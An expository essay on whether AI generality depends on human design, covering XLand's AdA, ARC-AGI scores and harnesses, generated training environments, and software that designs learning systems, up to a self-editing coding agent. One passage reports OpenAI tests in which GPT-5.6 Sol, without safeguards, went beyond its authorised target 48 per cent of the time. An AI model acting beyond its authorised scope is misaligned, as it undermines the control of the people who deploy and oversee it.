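*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes an agent called AdA and comes closer to separating these causes. In its version of XLand, each task has its own rules for how objects interact. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. Some of these rules may be hidden from the player.

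AdA gets several tries at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. After training, its parameters no longer change, but its memory carries over from one try to the next. To do well, it has to experiment in the early tries and apply the results in the later ones. People wrote the rule that adjusts the network during training, but they didn't program a procedure for learning between tries. Training produced this second, faster way of learning, which uses the network's memory.

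AdA scored higher with extra tries on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. The researchers also compared it with people on 30 handmade tasks. AdA improved about as quickly as the people did, although they complained of a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. People could do a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to move another, which was extremely rare in training. AdA did better on a task that probably required more precise control than the people could manage.

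To measure the effect of task variety, the Adaptive Agents Team trained identical agents on two pools of tasks. The smaller pool had 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games), and the larger had 25 billion (50,000 worlds combined with 500,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks. The difference was greatest on the tasks they were worst at, and greater for a large network than for a small one. The researchers had not changed the agents' design, so the improvement came from the larger pool of tasks.

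But the environment had this effect only on a suitable network. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size did not learn to adapt until the researchers gave it attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at particular moments in its past. The structure did have to allow for this kind of learning, as a supporter of the limits claim can point out, but nobody had invented attention for XLand. AdA's best network was a transformer, which engineers had used for language before the team trained it to move coloured cubes. A structure can evidently fit many tasks that its designers did not have in mind.

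### Why predicting text trains many tasks at once

Language models get their variety from text, without a task generator. In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every word that might come next, and its penalty is

−log₂(probability of the word that did come next)

The penalty is 3 bits if the model gave the correct next word a probability of 1/8, and 1 bit if it gave it 1/2. Anything that helps the model predict the next word lowers its total penalty. Completing "The capital of Kenya is" takes geography, and completing "17 + 25 =" takes arithmetic. Information from earlier in the plot helps to predict the name after "the murderer was" in the last chapter of a detective story. The developers specify one task and one test of success, but the text contains thousands of smaller tasks.

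A network could in principle memorise each answer separately, but it has a limited number of parameters. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and storing a method for adding takes far fewer parameters than storing all the sums. A method also works for sums that never appeared in training.

Rare skills do little to reduce a model's average penalty per word. If one word in a million is the answer to a sum, and knowing how to add saves 3 bits each time, the average falls by only three millionths of a bit. A small network may do better to use its parameters for more common patterns. This might be one reason arithmetic improved abruptly with size in some early models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites figures for three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters was right 1 per cent of the time, one with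 13 billion 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion 80 per cent. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are, because some of them disappear under a finer measure of success.

Nobody structured these networks for addition, so the simplest version of the limits claim does not hold for them. Krakauer and colleagues would still not call the result intelligence. They call the abilities "knowledge-in" because the models extract them from an environment that was already full of knowledge. In their view, the ability to apply a few ideas to many problems by analogy distinguishes a mathematician from a calculator, which also beats people at arithmetic. They consider this ability unproven in language models.

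The distinction between having skills and being able to learn new ones is useful, since a long list of skills does not establish that a model can learn more. But a model that can add two numbers it has never seen together has done more than store knowledge. It is harder to tell which tasks are new to a model trained on a large part of the internet. When it translates a letter, it may be drawing on thousands of translations in its training text.

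Some researchers think the apparent jumps occur because larger models are better at using examples in the prompt. Like AdA, these models pick up the task without any change to their parameters.

### Whether reward adds skills or only reliability

Developers often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. The models then do much better on such problems. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that the base model, which has had only pretraining, catches up if allowed many attempts at each problem. This made the improvement look like little more than tuning of abilities the base model already had.

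The measure is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 5 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 90 per cent but makes the model's answers so uniform that it never solves the second. The average chances of success are then as follows.

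| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 29% | 50% |
| 200 | 99% | 50% |

The trained version is the better choice for a single attempt, but with 200 attempts the base model solves both problems and the trained model solves only the first. In this example, training made one existing ability reliable and removed another. If real training works the same way, reinforcement learning fits the limits claim well, and the breadth of these models comes from pretraining.

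However, this measure can overstate the base model's ability. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Researchers can reduce this problem by checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

Replies later in 2025 reported that models did gain new skills when training went on for longer, or when it taught them to combine skills they already had. Combining skills is a case where both sides can be partly right. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95 per cent, it will produce the proof about once in three attempts. The base model could already do each step, but getting the whole proof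 from it would have meant checking about a million attempts.

A model that gives every word some probability will eventually write any text, so the claim that it already had an ability means little without a limit on the number of attempts. With a reasonable limit, experiments can test the claim, and the answer seems to depend on the length and content of the training. The dispute is only about which part of training produced the skill, and neither side's results require a person to have designed it.

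### Training on generated environments

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) tests whether more varied reinforcement learning improves a language model outside the subject of its training, using a comparison much like CoinRun's. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 programming problems, all of one type in one run and spread over four types in another. The four types were called induction, abduction, deduction and fuzzing. In related work, deduction usually means predicting a program's output, and abduction means working back from an output to an input.

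Spreading the problems out improved the model's programming at least as much as training on 25,000 real competition problems did, and more by one measure. It also improved the model's results on two sets of mathematics problems, although the reinforcement learning covered only programming. But the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and the researchers scored the mathematics by success on a single attempt, so the result doesn't show whether the training taught the model to solve new problems or made it more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

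Other researchers train agents to carry out tasks with software. The method in *Agent World Model* (2026) automatically produces small working applications, each with a database and tools for the agent to use. It has produced 1,000 applications with 10,000 tasks. Training on only 10 of these applications made the agent much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Training on 100 improved the agent greatly, and training on 526 improved it further.

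*Agent World Model* reports that these gains carry over to domains outside the training, on three benchmarks made by other people. This is better evidence than a test from the same generator would be. However, the benchmarks it uses to compare different numbers of environments also test the use of software tools, so only the subject changed, not the kind of activity. For example, an agent that learns in a simulated shop to look up a record before changing it can do the same in a simulated clinic.

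*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) describes similar work on agents that operate applications through the screen. Their success rate rose with each increase in the number of generated training environments, from 240 to 480 to 969. The researchers conclude that the agents are learning the underlying logic of applications and that performance will keep rising with more environments. But the same method generated the 149 test environments, so the agents might have learned patterns specific to that method instead. Continued improvement is not guaranteed either. In CoinRun, the deeper network gained less than one percentage point when the number of training levels went from 12,000 to unlimited, although it had little room left to improve.

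Software supplies more of the five inputs in both projects than it did for AlphaZero, whose developers programmed the rules of every game. A program writes the environments, but people write that program, choose the kind of application, and provide a pretrained language model. People also choose the learning rule, though some researchers have begun to automate that choice.

### Who chooses the held-out tasks

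People chose the family of tasks in all of these experiments, and a score on held-out tasks depends heavily on that choice. XLand's generated test tasks used the same objects, physics and basic relations as the training tasks, and the researchers kept the goals short enough for a person to understand quickly. A hypothetical agent might succeed at 95 per cent of tasks from the family it was trained on and 20 per cent of tasks from just outside it, such as those with a chasm. It would score 87.5 per cent on a test with 90 tasks from inside the family and 10 from outside, but 27.5 per cent if the proportions were reversed.

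This makes it hard for either side to win the argument. Whenever an agent succeeds at a held-out task, a defender of the limits claim can say that the agent's structure must already have fitted the whole family of tasks. If the defender can define the family after seeing the results, no experiment can count against the claim. To test the claim properly, someone has to name in advance tasks that the system's structure does not fit. Likewise, people who think training has produced a general system have to accept tasks they did not choose, which is part of the purpose of tests such as ARC-AGI.

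Larger families may not be enough in any case. Dupoux and colleagues argue that no training data, however large, can cover every situation a system will meet in use, because unusual cases never run out and the world keeps changing. They accept that pretraining followed by further training for a particular use is a step in the right direction, but it still takes a lot of human work and isn't guaranteed to succeed. They want systems that keep learning from whatever they meet. AdA does this for a few minutes at a time, but its memory is wiped when each task ends, so nothing it learned carries over to the next.

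## How general current systems are, in tests and in use

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests give a system tasks that its makers did not choose. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs them on new models from most of the large AI companies.

### Puzzles with a new rule every time

Each task in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid of each pair might contain several grey shapes, and the second the same shapes with the largest one in red. The solver should then colour the largest shape in the new grid red and leave the rest alone. An answer with even one wrong square counts as a failure.

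Every task has its own rule, so knowing the answers to a thousand tasks does not give the answer to the next. The tasks also require very little knowledge, since a solver has to recognise objects, count them and notice symmetry, but doesn't need any history or chemistry. ARC Prize keeps the tasks it uses for scoring secret, so developers cannot solve them in advance. But all the tasks share a format, so a system can still practise on many similar ones and may learn which rules to try first.

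Language models did poorly on the first version for about five years, until a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent in December 2024. ARC Prize released a harder version in 2025, whose tasks often combine several rules. That year 1,455 teams entered a contest to solve it, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24 per cent, at a computing cost of 20 cents a task. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent. The two scores are not directly comparable because contestants work under strict limits on computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Still, the contestants built their programs for these puzzles, while OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 for office work, programming and science.

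### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to work out what each action does by trying it, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, but a typical person would not score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the public games that the average tester scored 48.

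The best model available at the benchmark's release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the revised scoring, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent and beat five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

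The following scores, in per cent, are from ARC Prize's results as they stood in late November 2026.

| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
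| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, gives the limits claim some support. It is good at static puzzles but very poor at tasks where it has to find things out by acting. GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern in July. Evidently a model can become very good at one test of novelty without getting much better at another.

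ARC Prize does not state in its list which harness produced each score. The figure for GPT-6 agrees with Astra's result on the more favourable harness, so the near-perfect scores since then may also come from similarly favourable harnesses.

### What the harness adds

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score and found two causes in the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the private reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it passed 175,000 characters.

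OpenAI then kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long record with a summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward any notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory management features, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run with the Standard harness.

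TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra, using the adapter and no reasoning effort, beat its best score on the Standard harness by 34 points. But the title overstates the harness's role, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features when it scored 38.3 per cent. The comparison is rough, since Sol played the public games and Astra's scores are from the hidden ones, but the gap of about 60 points is so large that most of it must come from changes in the model.

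People designed the memory features, and more than a third of Astra's score depends on them. A defender of the origin claim can point to this, and it belongs in the inventory of human contributions that Brooks wanted. But the features contain no information about the games. Engineers made them for long conversations and programming jobs, and they do for the model roughly what an intact short-term memory does for a person. If the origin claim means that people must specify what makes a system general, a memory that serves any task is a small part of that specification, but nobody specified how to explore an unfamiliar game.

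The gap also supports a modest version of the limits claim. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Astra performs worse under the Standard harness, where conditions differ from its training. A more adaptable system would keep better notes. ARC Prize takes this view and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95 per cent for Opus 5. This is the vendor's own result, and ARC Prize still lists the model at 30.16 per cent.

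In another experiment, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards and patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. A harness is therefore not entirely a human contribution either, since people supplied a place to run code but the model wrote the software specific to the game.

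### Practice on similar games

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format were public. It has not explained the model's jump from earlier scores, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training a plausible explanation. Anthropic could have had annotators label useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, without access to the hidden games, and then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and the discovery of rules.

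Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Witness, offers a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. If it had become better at unfamiliar games in general, both scores should have risen by similar amounts. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, although his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

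Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a bad result on one unusual game could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scores far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less.

Practice probably explains part of the rise. If so, the rise resembles the results of DeepMind's XLand experiments, where training helped most with new tasks from the same family. Ning expects progress here to follow the same path as in programming, where models first mastered short exercises, then competitions, and now work on whole projects. Each stage gave developers a new target for training, and the family of tasks grew. If the families keep growing while the models' basic design stays much the same, the design cannot have been what confined them to the earlier ones. This holds even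 if, as a defender of the limits claim can say, developers are tuning the models to one family after another.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence

When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say AGI was created around then, perhaps with this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his remark and a warning from independent researchers that the record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's account of the adapter does not support that warning, because the adapter changes what the model can remember and includes no hints about how to play.

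ARC Prize has better reasons for caution. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games are small, each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In a new job, the goal may be unclear or may change, the same action may have different results, and a worker can't restart after a mistake.

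Still, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected even a model that solved a game to need more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. In ARC Prize's replays, models of this class tend either to misunderstand a game completely or, once they understand it, to use about as few actions as people do.

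The count of actions covers only experience within the game, but Chollet would also count everything a model met in training, including any practice on similar games. So Astra can learn a new game of this type with as little experience of it as a person needs. These games were too small to measure whether it could learn a new kind of work as readily.

### Strange intelligence

Astra's results fit badly with the usual scale, on which machines start out narrow, become general at about the human level and then surpass it. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with strengths and weaknesses unlike those familiar from people. Such an intelligence is superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others, and even within one field it can combine superhuman insight with mistakes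 that few people would make.

They build on Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, which far exceed people in narrow areas and fall far below them elsewhere. Like Schneider, they doubt that AI must become human-like in its general ability before it becomes superhuman. Their notion of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that anyone can reduce it to a single number without arbitrary choices.

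Which of two systems counts as more general can depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose system A scores 95 in mathematics and 20 in household repairs, and system B scores 60 in both. If the tasks count equally, A averages 57.5 and ranks below B. If mathematics counts for 70 per cent, A averages 72.5 and ranks above B. Real comparisons involve thousands of kinds of task, and there is no neutral way to list them, let alone weight them. Human beings are not a neutral standard either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that our plans fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and that a dolphin could fault us for being unable to communicate by echolocation.

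An absurd mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, because a strange intelligence will make some mistakes of that sort however capable it becomes. An excellent score on one kind of test also does not justify conclusions about other kinds. An IQ test may indicate broader abilities in people because those abilities tend to go together in humans, but there is no reason to expect the same in a language model. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7 per cent on one version of ARC-AGI and 2.55 per cent on the next.

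The argument goes too far if people use it to excuse every failure. A system can give one silly answer and still have great general ability, but a system that failed at most unfamiliar tasks would be narrow whatever its other talents. Some systems can also be compared without deciding how much weight each task deserves. If one system does at least as well as another at every task, and better at some, it is more capable on any scale. GPT-6.2, for instance, does at least as well as GPT-5.6 on all three versions of ARC-AGI. The argument does rule out a point at which a system stops being narrow and becomes general. Ethan Mollick similarly allows for unevenness when he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

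### Two forecasts about use

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected AI research and development to produce a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translating, designing a component or planning a route. Together they might cover everything people want done. One service would be developing new ones, so the collection as a whole would be general and would improve itself, even if no single service were general. Drexler argued against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own.

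The first view combines the claim that AI will mostly do bounded jobs with the claim that generality has to come from people. Drexler accepted the first claim but not the second, because automated development could extend the range of jobs.

Shadbolt made a firmer prediction in 2022, when he wrote that AI systems "remain singular task-achieving architectures". His best evidence was IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by answering questions on almost any subject. The obvious next step was to have it do a physician's work, but that requires constant switching between tasks and contexts, and IBM ended up with assistants for routine work.

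Shadbolt's phrase stopped being an accurate description of how AI systems are built within a year or so. The same model now drafts contracts, writes programs and plays video games, and its developers did not build a separate system for each. His prediction that AGI was not coming soon is harder to judge. He defined AGI as the ability to range reflectively across widely differing tasks and contexts, and current models do work across such tasks and contexts. But anyone who stresses "reflectively", or who wants reliability over months of work, can say that his prediction still holds.

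Drexler's forecast of many distinct services fits the market better than the underlying technology. Customers buy coding assistants, legal assistants and translation as separate products, but these products often share one model.

### General against specialised systems

General models can quickly replace specialised ones, as they have in competition mathematics. In 2024 DeepMind tested two systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems, working in ordinary English and within the contest's time limit. The International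 AI Safety Report recorded this as gold-medal performance.

These models owed their mathematical ability partly to specialised preparation. For its 2025 entry, Google DeepMind trained its model on a collection of good solutions and gave it general advice on how to approach olympiad problems. The specialisation was now in the training and instructions rather than in the system's structure. In 2026 OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about whether certain networks always have a set of loops that uses every link exactly twice. The same model has also finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a game AlphaProof could not play.

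In 2023, the news and data company Bloomberg trained a language model on text that was about half financial. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, was much better than Bloomberg's at answering questions about company reports. But small models trained for a single task, such as picking out names in financial agreements, still beat GPT-4 at that task.

Robotics may be going the same way, though the evidence comes from a developer. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots in tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot.

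General language models have not, however, taken over the job of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A likely reason is that text contains a lot of mathematicians' reasoning but very little about where the thousands of atoms in a protein lie. AlphaFold, which so impressed Goldfeder and colleagues, learned instead from structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Its network compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins and infers distances and angles. When a task requires a protein's structure, a language model gets better results by running AlphaFold as a tool than by predicting the structure itself.

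That arrangement, in which a general system calls on specialised ones, is close to what Drexler described. A system's training data and structure do limit it, but the arrangement suggests that a model trained on most of what people have written is limited mainly in matters that writing does not capture.

### The ladder of generality

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a way to measure generality without puzzles. They describe the history of computing as a ladder on which each step reduces the human effort needed to get a machine to do a new task.

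A company that wants to sort its letters into complaints and orders would need a new machine if it used special-purpose hardware. With a programmable computer, it could keep the same machine and write a program of rules. Machine learning replaced the rules with examples, so somebody had to label several thousand letters and decide which features to count. Deep learning removed the need to choose the features. A pretrained model has already learned a good deal about language and might need only a few hundred labelled letters. A model also trained to follow instructions needs only one sentence describing the task.

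People still put an enormous amount of work into the pretrained model. Suppose a specialised program takes 2,000 hours to build, and a general model takes a million hours, plus one hour for each new task. The general model takes less work in total once there are more than about 500 tasks, and hardly any of that work is specific to a task. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, would have had to start again for draughts.

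ARC-AGI-3 goes a little further than the last step, since the model doesn't get even a sentence of instructions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of extrapolating. They accept that the effort has fallen sharply for translation and for games that a computer can simulate, but argue that it has not fallen in the same way where mistakes are serious and simulation is hard. Self-driving cars took decades of road testing, and a better general model would not have removed the need for it.

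### Limits of ability and choices about use

IBM's Watson failed as a physician because it could not do the work. Many of today's narrow products are narrow because companies configured a general model for one role. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes "Astra for Law", a configuration of its general model for lawyers that scores higher than the plain version on a set of legal assignments. The underlying model also builds websites and interprets biological data, and customers can use the plain version for other work, such as making spreadsheets.

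Price also narrows the roles models are given. Anthropic recommends its smallest current model for simple work in bulk, such as classifying documents, and reserves Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks. Using a model only to sort invoices therefore doesn't show that it can do nothing else.

Companies may limit how a model is used because they don't trust it. OpenAI tested what its models do when they face a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was authorised to work on 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the tests. A company that confines a model like Sol to a few tools and one database does so by choice, but because it cannot rely on the model to stay within bounds. Live Science reports that OpenAI also dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so the public cannot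 use that model because of its risks rather than a lack of ability.

Current systems are still limited, mostly in how long and open-ended their work can be. Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to manage its own notes over a single game, and a year-long job demands far more memory. A person in such a job also keeps learning from it, while a deployed model's parameters stay fixed. Employers therefore have good reason to give these systems tasks with a clear end and a checkable result. But within such tasks, a current model can handle a far wider range of subjects than most of its users allow, so the narrowness of AI products is weak evidence for the limits claim.

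## Experiments in which software designs learning systems

People designed and trained the models that took these tests, sometimes with help from earlier models. The successor claim is about what happens when software does the designing. Over the past decade, researchers have handed more and more of the five inputs to software, first the starting structure, then the learning rule and the code around a model. By 2026 they had handed over most of the work of turning a pretrained model into an assistant.

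### The starting structure

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, then at Google, used one neural network to design others. This network, the controller, wrote a plan for a new network layer by layer. A program then built the new network, trained it on colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and measured its accuracy on photographs not used in training. The controller received this accuracy as its reward and became more likely to produce plans like the successful ones. Turing had a human experimenter do the same job, trying one child machine after another.

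After the search had tried 12,800 networks, the best one mislabelled 3.65 per cent of the test photographs, slightly fewer than the best comparable human design. Each layer had 64 possible settings, which allows about 10²⁷ different networks of 15 layers, but all of them are convolutional networks for labelling small pictures. Zoph and Le chose the types of layer, the task, the learning rule and the test, so their search could only produce a network that was better at this one task.

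### The learning rule

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search that had to find the learning rule as well. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction, and learned from the correct answer. At the start all three parts were empty. The search then repeated four steps:

1. Pick a few programs at random and copy the one with the best score.
2. Change the copy at random, for example by adding or deleting an instruction.
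3. Score the changed copy on some small learning tasks and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest program.

The instructions were basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying two matrices. None of them was a method of learning, and nearly every program that can be built from them is useless. The search still found neural networks that learn by gradient descent. Its best program was right about 84 per cent of the time when telling apart two kinds of object in small photographs, compared with about 82 per cent for a simple network designed by people.

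The search could also start from an existing algorithm and adapt it. On tasks where memorising was a risk, it added something like dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's signals so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. On tasks that required fast learning, it made the learning steps smaller as training went on.

This is fairly direct evidence that a learning rule need not come from a person. But people had known about gradient descent and dropout for years, and the programs the search found were small and narrow.

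Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) describe a search that produced a new rule for reinforcement learning in *disco rl*, and published the full results in *Nature*. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had shown that software could find a complete rule of this kind, including what an agent should predict.

A learning rule is normally an equation that experts write for changing an agent in response to its experience. Oh and colleagues replaced the equation with a network, the "meta-network". It started with random parameters, so the first agents that used it changed more or less at random. Hundreds of agents learned in parallel, each in its own game and all using the same meta-network. A program measured how well the agents did, calculated how to change each of the meta-network's parameters to make them do better, and made those changes. The agents also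 made extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and these turned out to carry information about events in the near future, such as large rewards.

Oh and colleagues developed the first version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents in 46 other environments, including a version of the platform game CoinRun. They then added those 46 environments to the development set to produce a second version, Disco103. They tested both rules on a survival game, a dungeon game and a box-pushing puzzle, none of which they had used to develop either rule. They report that the rules beat or came close to the best existing methods on a number of these benchmarks, although the new games differed radically from the old ones in what an agent sees and can do. The rule also improved as the development games became more numerous and varied, much as agents in CoinRun improved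 with more levels.

The rule was tuned on one set of games but also worked on quite different ones, which is more than we would expect from the limits claim. The agents it trains are still narrow, like AlphaZero's networks, because each learns a single game. But software found this rule, unlike AlphaZero's algorithm, which people wrote.

People still wrote the procedure that trained the meta-network. Some rule has to come first, but natural selection suggests that it can be very crude.

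### The code around the model

Engineers also spend much of their time on ordinary code that makes training faster or a model more useful. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, searches for better code much as AutoML-Zero does, but a language model, rather than a random process, writes the changes.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A programmer supplies instructions, initial code, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores code. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from its database and has a language model modify them. It runs the new versions, scores them with the evaluator, and adds the best ones that work correctly to the database. It also keeps the programs varied so that one early success does not displace all the others.

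*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits among AlphaEvolve's uses. DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to improve the code that multiplies large matrices when training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. DeepMind says the new code was 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

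These figures imply that the old code took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, because code that is 23 per cent faster finishes in about 19 per cent less time, and 19 per cent of 5 per cent is roughly 1 per cent. Even if this code took no time, the saving would be about 5 per cent. AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts of training to speed it up much further.

This is a modest case of the successor claim, because a Gemini model helped make later Gemini models cheaper to train but did not make them more general. Other groups have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

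### An agent that edits itself

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar search to an agent's own code. They tested changes to the code on programming problems, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof that a change would be an improvement.

The first agent consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a simple harness with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined the records of its own attempts at programming problems, proposed a new feature, and wrote it into a copy of its code. The copy then tried 10 problems, and the system discarded it if it could no longer edit code. The remaining copies tried 50 more problems, and in the main test the most promising tried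 another 140. The system added all the remaining copies to the archive.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, the success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 problems that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The gain on the full set was therefore nearly a third smaller. Choosing the best of many noisy scores commonly has this effect, because some of the winners were partly lucky.

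Most of the gain was real, though, and much of it carried over to another model and another benchmark. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to try a problem several times and pick the best attempt. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the final harness, it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 19 per cent in the original harness. The agent that developed on SWE-bench also did twice as well on Polyglot as the first agent. The agent that developed on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

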